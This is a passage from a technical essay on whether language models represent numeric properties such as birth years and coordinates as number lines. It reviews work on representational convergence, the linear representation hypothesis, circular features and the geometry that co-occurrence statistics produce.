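The hypothesis concerns shape as well as information. Huh and colleagues describe a representation $f$ by its kernel, the inner product of each pair of items, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$. The kernel determines all the distances:

$$\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j)\rVert^2 = K(x_i,x_i) + K(x_j,x_j) - 2K(x_i,x_j)$$

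Two models with the same kernel therefore arrange their items in the same shape, apart from rotations and reflections.

Their theoretical argument assumes an idealised world in which text and images are lossless recordings of the same events. They consider networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from ones that don't. The best kernel for this task is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

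$$K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability of $a$ occurring near $b$, so the kernel is large for things that occur together more often than they would by chance. Lossless recordings preserve these probabilities, so a network trained on text and one trained on images would end up with the same kernel. As a check, Huh and colleagues laid out colours by how often they occur together in images and, separately, by their representations in language models. Both layouts roughly matched how people perceive colours.

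Real recordings lose information. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to see how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech, and two models can't converge if their data contain different information. Even in the idealised world, the models would share whatever shape the co-occurrences have, which would be a timeline only if people of similar ages tend to appear near one another in the data.

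To test for convergence, Huh and colleagues gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching images to vision models, then compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the average fraction shared reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is still well above chance, since unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for 1,024 items and ten neighbours. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

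Part of the convergence reported with other measures may be an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two effects that raise similarity scores even between unrelated activations. Wider models have more dimensions in which chance correlations can arise. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of captions and images many times, repeated the whole calculation each time, and counted only the similarity above the level that shuffled data usually reached.

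Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's capability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two kernels as a whole, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

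Two language models could both place people born in 1902 next to people born in 1905, while one stretched the nineteenth century and the other compressed it. Agreement about neighbours would therefore be enough to put birth years in rough order, but not to space them evenly.

Researchers still disagree about whether the overall geometry converges. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour counts and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between their results hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no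 consensus on what the representations converge towards.

Similarity between models may also have little to do with performance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights, so training had made the models less alike. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems where their reasoning failed, which counts against the idea that competence makes models more alike. The exact figures need some caution because Gröger and colleagues found that CKA, among other measures, rises with width. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity may be partly spurious and that a stronger hypothesis would need to examine how systems use their representations to perform tasks.

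### Good answers from a bad map

Two studies suggest that networks can perform well without coherent internal structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. By the usual standards, the models seemed to have learned the map. They almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes between intersections, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations with high accuracy.

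Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' behaviour was consistent with any single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The models often treated such routes differently. The researchers also reconstructed the street network that the models' directions implied, and found streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets. The models performed worse when forced to take detours.

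This matters for number lines because a probe can locate each item fairly well even when the model's behaviour doesn't fit any coherent layout, and someone who looked only at the probe's score would miss the problem.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. Others learned by gradient descent, the usual training method, to reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network had very different internal structure, but this difference couldn't be seen in the images they drew, which were nearly identical. In the evolved networks, changing one weight could alter a meaningful feature of the picture, such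 as how far the skull's mouth was open. In the trained networks, similar changes tended to distort several unrelated parts.

Kumar and colleagues call the structure of the trained networks "fractured" and "entangled". In a fractured representation, the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, for instance by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. In an entangled one, features that ought to be independent affect each other. A fractured representation of birth years might have one scale for musicians and another for politicians, with no common direction that orders both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same problem, but their experiment used very small networks.

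A defender of the argument from performance can reply that both systems had narrow training. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, and they accept that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts detached from reality. Training a network to draw one skull does not favor a representation in which the mouth can open. A language model's training text includes dates in biographies, obituaries, family trees and arguments about who influenced whom, so a common scale would be more useful to it. Wentworth's conditions support the same expectation, because they require a regulator to keep a full account of a system only if the regulator could face a wide range of tasks.

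The Manhattan experiment gives this reply some support. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on random walks through the city did much better on their tests of coherence than models trained on efficient routes. Random walks include turns that efficient routes avoid, so the model had to learn more of the map. The models with the worst maps were the ones that failed on detours, as one would expect if generalisation requires structure.

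But this reply limits the argument from performance to models that pass harder tests, such as working out dates that the training text never states. If good directions on ordinary trips don't show that a model generalises, then correct answers to ordinary questions about birth years don't show it either. The reply also doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues. Their trained and evolved networks behave almost identically on every input they can receive, so performance on the task can't explain why one representation is better organised than the other.

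### More facts or a better arrangement

If good performance produces structure, then better models should have clearer structure. Researchers can test this by probing models of different sizes, and the early results were mixed. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tried to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the representations of several older models, including BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words. They scored each probe by how much it reduced error compared with the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction rose from 0.45 in the base version of BERT to 0.56 in the large version, and from 0.40 to 0.47 in RoBERTa. Even so, the probes' average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres.

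Word2Vec, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.50. Only the large BERT scored higher, though Word2Vec had learned from far more text than BERT or RoBERTa. Word2Vec can't answer a question about where a city is. Geographic structure can evidently exist in a system that performs none of the benchmark tasks, so finding it in a language model doesn't show that the need to perform well produced it.

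Without using a probe, Liétard and colleagues also compared the average similarity of two cities in the same country with that of two cities in different countries. The gap between these averages grew from 0.06 in the smaller BERT to 0.12 in the larger one, but shrank from 0.03 in the smaller RoBERTa to 0.01 in the larger one. They drew no conclusion about the effect of model size. In the larger RoBERTa, the probe was more accurate but the cities were less clearly grouped by country.

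In later work, *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) probed more models, from many families, for the coordinates of 39,504 places and found a much steadier trend. Within each family, R² tended to rise with model size, as it did for Gurnee and Tegmark in Llama 2. Even tiny models contained some geographic information. But the large BERT, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size.

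Larger models usually have longer activations, which give a probe more coordinates to work with. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each activation to a copy of itself. The probes did slightly worse, and they concluded that the extra dimensions did not explain the trend. This is a weak control. Their probe was a ridge regression. If a coordinate with weight $w$ appears twice, the regression can give each copy a weight of $w/2$, and the penalty on large weights falls from $\lambda w^2$ to

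$$\lambda\left[(w/2)^2 + (w/2)^2\right] = \lambda w^2/2$$

Copying the activation is therefore the same as halving the penalty, and gives the probe no new directions. A wider model does provide new directions, so part of the improvement could still come from width. Compressing all the activations to the same number of dimensions would be a better check.

Godey and colleagues also found that larger models' errors were more uneven across countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which divides the differences between countries' errors by the total error. The coefficient can rise even if no country's error does. If two countries have errors of 10 and 6, their formula gives 0.25. If both errors fall by 2, it gives 0.33, although the gap is unchanged. The result therefore shows that larger models' errors are less evenly distributed in relative terms, but not that their maps are more distorted.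 Places in countries that the training text mentions more often had smaller errors, which suggests that exposure accounts for some of the unevenness.

All these probes are trained to predict the true coordinates, so their scores depend on both how many places a model knows and how well it arranges them. Suppose two models perfectly arrange the places they know, but one knows 60 per cent of the towns in a test and the other knows 90 per cent. If the probe predicts the average for every unknown town, and the known and unknown towns are similarly spread out, R² will be 0.6 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, even though their arrangements are equally good.

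Heinzerling and Inui's scores are less affected, because their target was the model's own answers. On this measure, the two sizes of Llama 2 score almost the same. Going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters changed the best R² by between −0.04 and +0.06 across the six properties, with gains for four of them and losses for latitude and longitude. The comparison covers only two models from one family, tested on popular names, so it isn't conclusive, but it gives little support to the idea that larger models arrange numeric properties better, as opposed to storing more of their values.

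Gröger and colleagues found growing agreement about neighbours, which is better evidence that arrangement changes with capability because it doesn't depend on a model recalling particular facts. But their finding concerns captions in general, so it provides little evidence about dates or latitudes. A more direct test would compare several sizes of one recent model, using only names for which every size gives the correct number and probes with the same number of dimensions. El-Shangiti and colleagues filtered their names similarly, but the models they compared all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

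## The view that models encode concepts as directions

Heinzerling and Inui's second reason for expecting this structure is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. If this holds for concepts in general, it should hold for birth years and latitudes too. This reason doesn't depend on how well a model performs.

The idea is older than large language models. In the word vectors of 2013, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so adding one fixed vector changed a word's gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the popularity of the term "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and count 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

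Researchers use the term for claims of very different strength. Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates a weak version, in which some features (things about the input that the network keeps track of) are directions, from a strong one, in which all of them are. Heinzerling and Inui's argument needs the strong version, because the weak one could be true even if no numeric property were linear. But most of the evidence supports only the weak version, and as Smith points out, finding many linear features doesn't show that all features are linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal, scalable and disentangled directions "almost certainly false" for transformers.

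Evidence that a model encodes one concept linearly doesn't show that it encodes another that way. Lee and colleagues cite a study of two models, GPT-J and OLMo, in which a linear map took countries to their capitals but no linear map took companies to their chief executives. They also list Gurnee and Tegmark's work on latitude, longitude and release dates as support for the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions. If we count that work as evidence for the hypothesis, we can't also use the hypothesis to predict its results.

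Heinzerling and Inui cite a theory of why directions arise, which would support the argument better than a list of examples.

### How training could produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from an idealised picture of language in which $m$ concepts, each either on or off, underlie every text. Each possible next token corresponds to one setting of all the concepts, so "king" and "queen" might match on everything except gender. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some concepts, including royalty, and leaves others open. The model has to learn the probability of each possible setting of the open concepts.

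It calculates these probabilities with the softmax function, as real language models do in their last step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for the context and $g(y)$ is an output vector that belongs to the token $y$. Dividing one token's probability by another's removes the denominator, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king} \mid x)}{p(\text{queen} \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big)$$

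So the difference between two output vectors determines the odds between the two tokens. Suppose gender is independent of every other concept. Then in any context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" should equal the odds of "man" against "woman". The vector differences for the two pairs must therefore have the same inner product with every such $f(x)$, and they can differ only in directions in which those $f(x)$ have no component. This is the paper's first explanation of why one direction could represent gender in general.

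Real concepts are rarely independent, but the same structure appeared in Jiang and colleagues' simulations even when they chose the dependencies between concepts at random. Their second explanation relies on gradient descent. When the context makes clear that the ruler is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing $f(x)\cdot(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king}))$. With the context vectors held fixed, this means finding a direction that separates female contexts from male ones, and gradient descent tends towards the direction that separates them by the widest margin. "Woman" and "man" pose the same problem, so the difference between their vectors ends up pointing the same way.

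The theorems about gradient descent cover only a simplified part of training, in which each context determines a single concept and the only goal is to push certain probabilities towards zero. In simulations of the fuller task with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Jiang and colleagues also compared French and Spanish versions of the same sentences in Llama 2 7B. The average difference between the two versions' activations aligned more closely with the matching difference between output vectors than with those for unrelated concepts. The similarities were lower than in the simulations, which the researchers suggest is partly because abstract concepts need not be one-dimensional.

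### From two values to many

Every concept in this theory has two values. Two points always lie on a line, so testing whether a property forms a number line requires at least three values.

With three values, the softmax can even work against a straight line. Suppose a model had single tokens for 1900, 1910 and 1920, with output vectors evenly spaced along a direction $u$, so that $g_t = g_0 + tu$ for $t = 0, 1, 2$. The score of each token would be

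$$f(x)\cdot g_t = f(x)\cdot g_0 + t\,\big(f(x)\cdot u\big)$$

If the output vectors for years lie on a straight line, the score either rises steadily with the year $t$, falls steadily or stays flat, so no activation could make a year in the middle of the range, such as 1910, the single most likely answer. A curve avoids this problem. For example, if the output vectors are $(t, -t^2/2)$ and the activation is $(s, 1)$, the score is $st - t^2/2$, which is highest at $t = s$. A result about two values therefore doesn't automatically extend to a scale. The constraint applies only to tokens that the model chooses between, so the activations of people's names could still lie on a straight line.

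One could also try to build a scale out of binary concepts, such as "born in 1900 or later", "born in 1910 or later" and so on. Someone born in 1935 would have the first four switched on, and someone born in 1905 only the first. If each concept had its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others, people three decades apart would be $\sqrt{3}$ apart in activation space, and the path from early to late would make a right-angle turn at every decade. A linear probe could still read the decade perfectly by adding up the coordinates. Jiang and colleagues' theory gives no reason for these directions to merge into one. In their simulations, different concepts tended to end up nearly at right angles, whether or not they were related. The example also breaks the theory's assumption that concepts can occur in any combination, because nobody is born after 1930 but before 1900.

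The theory's softmax formula also describes only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues note, whereas Heinzerling and Inui took their activations from about 30 per cent of the way through the model. Experiments consistently find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the earlier framework from which Jiang and colleagues took their definition of linearity handled only binary concepts that distinguish pairs of single tokens, such as "male" and "female". Llama 2 has no single token for 1902 because it writes years one digit at a time.

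### Two definitions, read closely

Heinzerling and Inui adapted Jiang and colleagues' definition to numbers. In their version, a numeric property has a linear representation if, for all pairs of entities $i$ and $j$ with different values, there is a steering vector $\vec{u}$ such that

$$\vec{x}_i - \vec{x}_j \in \text{Cone}(\vec{u}) = \{\alpha\vec{u} : \alpha > 0\}$$

Researchers add a steering vector to an activation to change the model's output. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the multiple of $\vec{u}$ that leads from entity $j$ to entity $i$. The representation is also monotonic if these multiples keep the order of the entities' values. For example, if $h$ has the largest value, $i$ the middle one and $j$ the smallest, then $\alpha_{hj}$ must be larger than $\alpha_{ij}$.

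Taken literally, the first definition allows a different $\vec{u}$ for each pair, so any two different activations satisfy it. Heinzerling and Inui presumably mean one vector for all pairs. But "all pairs" includes each pair in both orders. If $\vec{x}_i - \vec{x}_j = \alpha\vec{u}$ and $\vec{x}_j - \vec{x}_i = \beta\vec{u}$, adding the two equations gives $(\alpha + \beta)\vec{u} = 0$. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, $\vec{u}$ must be zero, which would make everyone's activation the same. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by always subtracting "off" from "on".

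The definition therefore makes sense only for pairs taken in order of value, with the larger first. But then the second definition adds nothing, because

$$\alpha_{hj} = \alpha_{hi} + \alpha_{ij} > \alpha_{ij}$$

follows from the first. The alternative is to let $\alpha$ be negative, so that linearity means only that the activations lie on a line. This seems closer to what Heinzerling and Inui intended, since they write that linearity says nothing about order. On this reading, a property is linear even if people born in 1900, 1910 and 1920 sit at positions 0, 5 and 1. Monotonicity rules that out but allows 0, 1 and 100. Even spacing would need a further condition, that $\alpha_{ij}$ be proportional to $q_i - q_j$, and neither definition includes it.

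Even when repaired, both definitions require the activations of all people to lie on one line, so the activations couldn't also encode differences such as profession. An activation couldn't even encode both a person's birth year and death year this way. Karl Popper lived from 1902 to 1994, George Orwell from 1903 to 1950 and Nina Foch from 1924 to 2008. Orwell is in the middle by birth year and Popper by death year, so the three activations can't lie on one line in both orders.

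Jiang and colleagues' definition avoids this problem too, because they compare tokens that differ in only one concept. The equivalent for birth years would be the names of two people who differ only in when they were born, but no real names form such a pair.

Heinzerling and Inui's experiments test weaker claims. The regression succeeds if some weighted sum of an activation's coordinates predicts the value, whatever else the activation contains. In the editing experiment, the researchers place the activations on a line themselves, and the model's answers could rise with position along that line even if no other person's activation were near it.

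The best direction for reading a value may also differ from the best direction for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, although software stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(b + p, p)$, where $b$ encodes birth year and $p$ profession. A probe reads $b$ by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. Raising $b$ by 1 without changing $p$ requires adding $(1, 0)$. Adding the probe's weights instead raises $b$ by 2 and lowers $p$ by 1. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of separate claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

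### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged the idea that every feature is a single direction. To distinguish a real two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones, they defined a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. They suggested latitude and longitude as a possible example of independent parts. A circle doesn't split this way because, however one rotates the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

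Engels and colleagues searched for such features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations that each group could rebuild. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed circular arrangements, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, by a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

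They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they scored 125 and 143 out of 144. For the intervention, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(d) = \big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

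The researchers replaced the original day's point on the circle with another day's point and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the model's preference towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they moved the point inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

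This is good evidence that a circle is enough for the task, but weaker evidence that the model needs one, because the main comparisons replaced five principal components or the whole activation rather than moving along a single line. Having a circle also doesn't mean a model can use it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, which is about what guessing would give.

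Engels and colleagues also asked whether the circle was continuous. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring*, by contrast, found evidence for seven discrete states. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they found so few interpretable features of this type, and whether their theory is the best description of what models do.

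For number lines, the most relevant of these findings is the one about years. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, looked at the same GPT-2 activations in three dimensions and saw a curve that bends through all three, rather than a straight line. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, with a Spearman correlation of more than 0.99 between their position and the true order. These activations were for the years themselves, such as "1943", not for the names of people born in them.

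### Linear without being one-dimensional

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper that popularised the hypothesis, replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the original definition conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim the important one. It requires that features combine by addition, and that multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes the feature's strength but not its meaning. A circle in a plane can meet both conditions. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a small flat subspace.

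Modell and colleagues give a formal version of this multidimensional hypothesis. The activation for an input $x$ is a sum over the features present in it:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x), \qquad v_f(x) \in V_f, \quad \lVert v_f(x)\rVert = 1$$

Here $\rho_f$ is the strength of the feature and $v_f$ is a vector of length 1 in the feature's subspace $V_f$. The vector $v_f$ is fixed in the one-dimensional version, but in the multidimensional version it can vary with the feature's value. For example, a feature for days could have one vector for Monday and another for Thursday.

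If scaling a vector changes only the feature's strength, a model can't encode years along a line that runs straight out from zero, because doubling the vector for an early year would turn it into the vector for a later one. A second dimension avoids this. Let the vector for a year be $\rho(1, t)$, where $\rho$ is the feature's strength and $t$ is the position on the timeline. Doubling the vector doubles $\rho$ and leaves $t$ unchanged, while adding a multiple of $(0, 1)$ changes the year. Under the multidimensional hypothesis, even a simple timeline therefore needs two dimensions, which may be one reason Heinzerling and Inui's regressions did better with more than one component.

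Their second argument still holds, since they use "direction" for any low-dimensional linear subspace, but its conclusion is now much weaker. If every concept has a small subspace, birth years have one too, but the years inside it could form a line, a circle or an unordered scatter. To determine how the years are arranged, Modell and colleagues have to add two assumptions that don't follow from linearity. If nearby values always have nearby vectors and different values have different ones, years lie in order along a curve. If the cosine similarity between the vectors of nearby years also depends on the gap between them in the same way across the whole range, equal stretches of time take up equal lengths of the curve.

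### What could refute the multidimensional version

A subspace can be as large as the whole activation space, so the hypothesis excludes nothing unless it limits the size of subspaces. A defender can also explain away a counterexample by splitting one feature into two, for example if birth years behave differently for musicians and politicians. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes such splits harder to justify by including in the hypothesis both the total number of features in the dictionary and the maximum number needed for any one input. Splitting birth year by profession increases the total, and a dictionary that grows with each new exception explains little.

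Lee and colleagues propose that researchers should name the model, layer, feature and dataset, and say in advance how much error they will accept. With a threshold R² of 0.7, Heinzerling and Inui's results for Llama 2 13B would support the claim for birth year (0.91) and count against it for elevation (0.43). A poor linear probe score would not refute the whole hypothesis, though. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that being readable by a linear decoder is a stronger requirement than being part of a linear sum, because many features sharing one space can interfere with each other.

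Evidence against addition would be more damaging. Suppose a researcher subtracted the model's average representation of musicians born in 1900 from its average representation of musicians born in 1950, and did the same for politicians. If features combine by addition and the groups are otherwise comparable, the two resulting vectors should be nearly the same, and adding either one should shift the model's answers for both professions. If the vectors had little in common, each worked only for its own profession, and the same happened when people were grouped by nationality, language or any other trait, then birth year would not be a feature that adds to others.

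Evidence against scaling would be just as serious, and it already exists for another type of network, the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found "onion" representations in these networks, in which a vector's length, as well as its direction, determines what it stands for. Lee and colleagues count this work among the counterexamples. For birth years, the equivalent would be a language model in which lengthening the vector for 1900 produced 1950, with no second dimension to keep the year separate from the strength.

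## The view that the geometry comes from text statistics

A small subspace could hold birth years in any arrangement, so something else must explain why they are in order. The order may come from the text itself. Writers tend to mention nearby times and places together, so a system that learns how often words appear near each other also learns something about where those times and places belong on a timeline or map. If this explanation is right, number lines should form even in a system that never answers questions.

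### Maps from newspapers

Psychologists made maps from text well before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to locate 50 large American cities using only articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the resulting table into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear among similar words, even if they never appear together. This made the method more practical than counting how often two cities shared a paragraph, because even Memphis and Nashville might never do so in a sample of a few million words. Louwerse and Zwaan then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that those with similar vectors were close together.

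In all three newspapers, the first axis of the map correlated with longitude and the second with latitude. The maps were rough, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.61 for longitude and 0.32 to 0.44 for latitude. Direct co-occurrences in a trillion words of web text gave similar correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. The distances don't determine which end of the map is north, because flipping the map leaves them unchanged. Later work extended the method to fiction, and *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that such maps don't strictly require any spatial computation.

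For population, Louwerse and Zwaan used a different statistic, the number of times a newspaper mentioned each city. These counts correlated with population at 0.61 to 0.85, but there were large exceptions. For example, the *New York Times* sample mentioned Washington 1,563 times and Houston, a city with more than twice as many people, 353 times.

These correlations show that text contains geographical information, but they don't predict what shape it should take in a set of vectors.

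### From co-occurrences to coordinates

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues, derives the shape mathematically. The derivation applies to static word vectors, which are fixed vectors that a system such as Word2Vec learns from co-occurrence statistics. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, which in the experiments means within 16 words. The normalised co-occurrence is

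$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The expression on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which also appeared in Huh and colleagues' argument that models converge. It and $M^\star$ are both zero when two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance. When the words appear together twice as often as expected, $M^\star$ is 0.67 and the pointwise mutual information is 0.69.

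Word2Vec's training approximately finds the vectors whose inner products best match this table. If $W$ holds one vector per row, the training minimises

$$\lVert WW^{\top} - M^\star \rVert^2$$

The vectors have far fewer coordinates than there are words, so they can't reproduce the whole table. The best approximation keeps only its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, $\lambda$. If $v_n$ is the $n$-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, the $n$-th coordinate of word $i$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_n}\,v_n(i)$.

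### Why distance produces waves

The central assumption is that the co-occurrence of two words for times or places depends only on the distance between them:

$$M^\star_{ij} = C(|x_i - x_j|)$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of word $i$ in time or space, and the function $C$ is called the kernel. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount doesn't change how closely they are associated. January and February, for example, should be as closely associated as June and July.

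An invented table for the four seasons shows what follows.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. Using the two lists as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), up to a common scale. The seasons form a circle in the right order, although the table contains only pairwise associations. A third eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.2. It moves spring and autumn slightly up and summer and winter slightly down, which bends the circle into the rim of a saddle. The last eigenvector, (1, 1, 1,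 1), is the same for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it.

The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a loop. Multiplying the table by a wave, $\cos(kx)$, means adding up the wave's values at all the words, weighted by how strongly each is associated with the word at $x$. Two words at distance $d$ on either side have the same weight, $C(d)$, and their values add up to

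$$\cos(k(x+d)) + \cos(k(x-d)) = 2\cos(kd)\cos(kx)$$

This is the wave's value at $x$ times a number that doesn't depend on $x$. Every such pair therefore returns a multiple of the same wave, and so does the total. The eigenvectors of a loop are waves that fit a whole number of times around it. For months, the sine and cosine that complete one cycle a year usually have the largest eigenvalues, and together make a circle. The waves with two cycles a year add the saddle shape that researchers call a Pringle.

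### A timeline with two ends

Historical years don't loop. A year near the end of the range has neighbours on only one side, so the pairs no longer match up and the calculation above fails. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for an exponential kernel, which fits the co-occurrences of months and years in Wikipedia well:

$$C(\Delta x) = e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$$

Positions run from −1 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the distance over which the association falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value. With very many words, multiplying by the table becomes an integral, and an eigenvector becomes a function $\phi$ that satisfies

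$$\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\,\phi(y)\,dy = \lambda\,\phi(x)$$

Differentiating both sides twice turns this into $\phi'' = -k^2\phi$, the equation of a vibrating string, so the solutions are again waves. The ends of the range determine which wavenumbers $k$ are possible. For sine waves, the condition is $\tan k = -\sigma k$. For cosine waves, after subtracting the average, it is $\tan k = k/(1 + \sigma(1+\sigma)k^2)$. The amplitude of the $n$-th component is

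$$a_n = \sqrt{\lambda_n} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

Longer waves have smaller $k$ and therefore larger amplitudes, so they come first in PCA. The table lists the first five components for $\sigma = 1$. The last column gives the R² of a linear probe that predicts position from all the components up to that row, assuming no noise.

| Component | Wave | Wavenumber | Amplitude | Share of variance | R² so far |
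|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 2.03 | 0.63 | 45% | 0.953 |
| 2 | cosine | 3.29 | 0.41 | 20% | 0.953 |
| 3 | sine | 4.91 | 0.28 | 9% | 0.991 |
| 4 | cosine | 6.36 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.991 |
| 5 | sine | 7.98 | 0.18 | 4% | 0.997 |

The first component, $\sin(2.03x)$, is close to a number line only over the middle of the range. It peaks at $x \approx 0.77$, where $2.03x = \pi/2$, and then falls. If the range were 1700 to 2020, the component would rise from 1736 to 1984 and fall after that, so 2020 would have the same value as 1948. The second component separates the two years because it is high in the middle of the range and low at both ends. The first two components form an arch when plotted against each other, and the third adds a ripple. The first component's R² of 0.953 would look excellent in an experiment, even though the component gets the order wrong at both ends.

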